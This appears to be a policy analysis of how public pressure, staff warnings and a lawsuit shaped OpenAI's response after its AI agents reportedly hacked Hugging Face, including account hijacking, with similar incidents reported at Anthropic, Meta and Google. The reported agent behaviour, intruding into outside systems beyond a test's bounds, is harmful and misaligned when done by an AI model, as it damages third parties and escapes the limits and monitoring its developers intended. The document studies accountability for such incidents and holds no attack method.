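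Meta then disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. 凤凰网 reports that Google disclosed a similar incident.

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's accident where to look for its own, which is a useful kind of peer influence even though Anthropic was not punishing OpenAI. The risk of public exposure may also have encouraged candour, because any of the hacked organisations could have traced an attack back as Hugging Face had.

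The disclosures also left the other companies in a weak position to criticise OpenAI. According to 杨, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, told the Times that OpenAI had done a poor job on security but other AI companies were not much better. If every company has the same fault, none looks careless by comparison, and the embarrassment that could drive a race to the top largely disappears.

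OpenAI's rivals said more about slowing down than they are known to have done. In June, Anthropic had backed only a coordinated pause. Amodei's essay and Altman's favourable reply came in September, after OpenAI's two-week pause had ended, so they can't have caused it. The pause may have helped prompt the essay and reply by showing that a leading company could stop part of its training for two weeks and stay in business.

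### Staff warnings and a lawsuit

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, says the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

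Independent researchers told the Times that OpenAI had similarly brushed them off at first when they reported flaws exposing its internal messages, its code and users' ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and acts promptly on flaws that researchers report.

If the employees' account is right, staff pressure failed when it could have done the most good. Executives faced no consequences at the time for ignoring a private email, but delaying the release would have hurt them a lot. The same emails became damaging once a reporter had them. But the Times published on 29 September, so its story can't have influenced anything OpenAI did in August.

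The lawsuit also came too late. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed it in California on the day of the Times report (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST is suing in its own name, claiming it had to divert work and resources to respond to the breach. It wants a court order against unauthorised computer access and unfair business practices that threaten serious harm. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

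A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the intrusion with knowledge or "willful blindness", so it must still persuade the court about what they knew, and the staff emails could help. Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

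OpenAI's lawyers must have expected lawsuits from the day the company admitted responsibility. That expectation could have encouraged OpenAI to tighten its security quickly. OpenAI still published the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which any plaintiff would want to quote, perhaps because its lawyers thought hiding it would look worse.

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, had made its demands without suing. It was investigating the breach with OpenAI, which had also given Hugging Face special access to its cyber tools. A private settlement or useful access might satisfy a victim without making anyone else safer, so a victim's interests can differ from the public's.

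### Why this was an easy test for public accountability

A single episode can rule out causes that came too late, such as the lawsuit and the Times report. It can also show that a mechanism is possible. In this case, a victim went public and the company responsible admitted its role within days. The episode can't show how often that happens, or what OpenAI would have done with Astra if its agents had never reached Hugging Face.

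Several things made public pressure unusually likely to work here. The victim had skilled security staff, kept good records and was willing to talk. People could see that breaking into another company was wrong without interpreting a safety framework. The damage appears to have been limited, which made it easier for OpenAI to be fairly open about it. Most of what the public wanted, such as better isolation and monitoring, also protected OpenAI.

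Anthropic's incidents had fewer of these advantages. Its models had broken into other organisations by April, but Anthropic discovered this only when it checked after OpenAI's admission in July. For about three months, reporters, customers and legislators had nothing to react to.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May. That caused no public outcry at the time either, even though the same two companies were involved. A broken safety promise would usually be even harder to notice. For example, if OpenAI had skipped one of its tests for biological weapons, Hugging Face would have found no sign of it in its own records.
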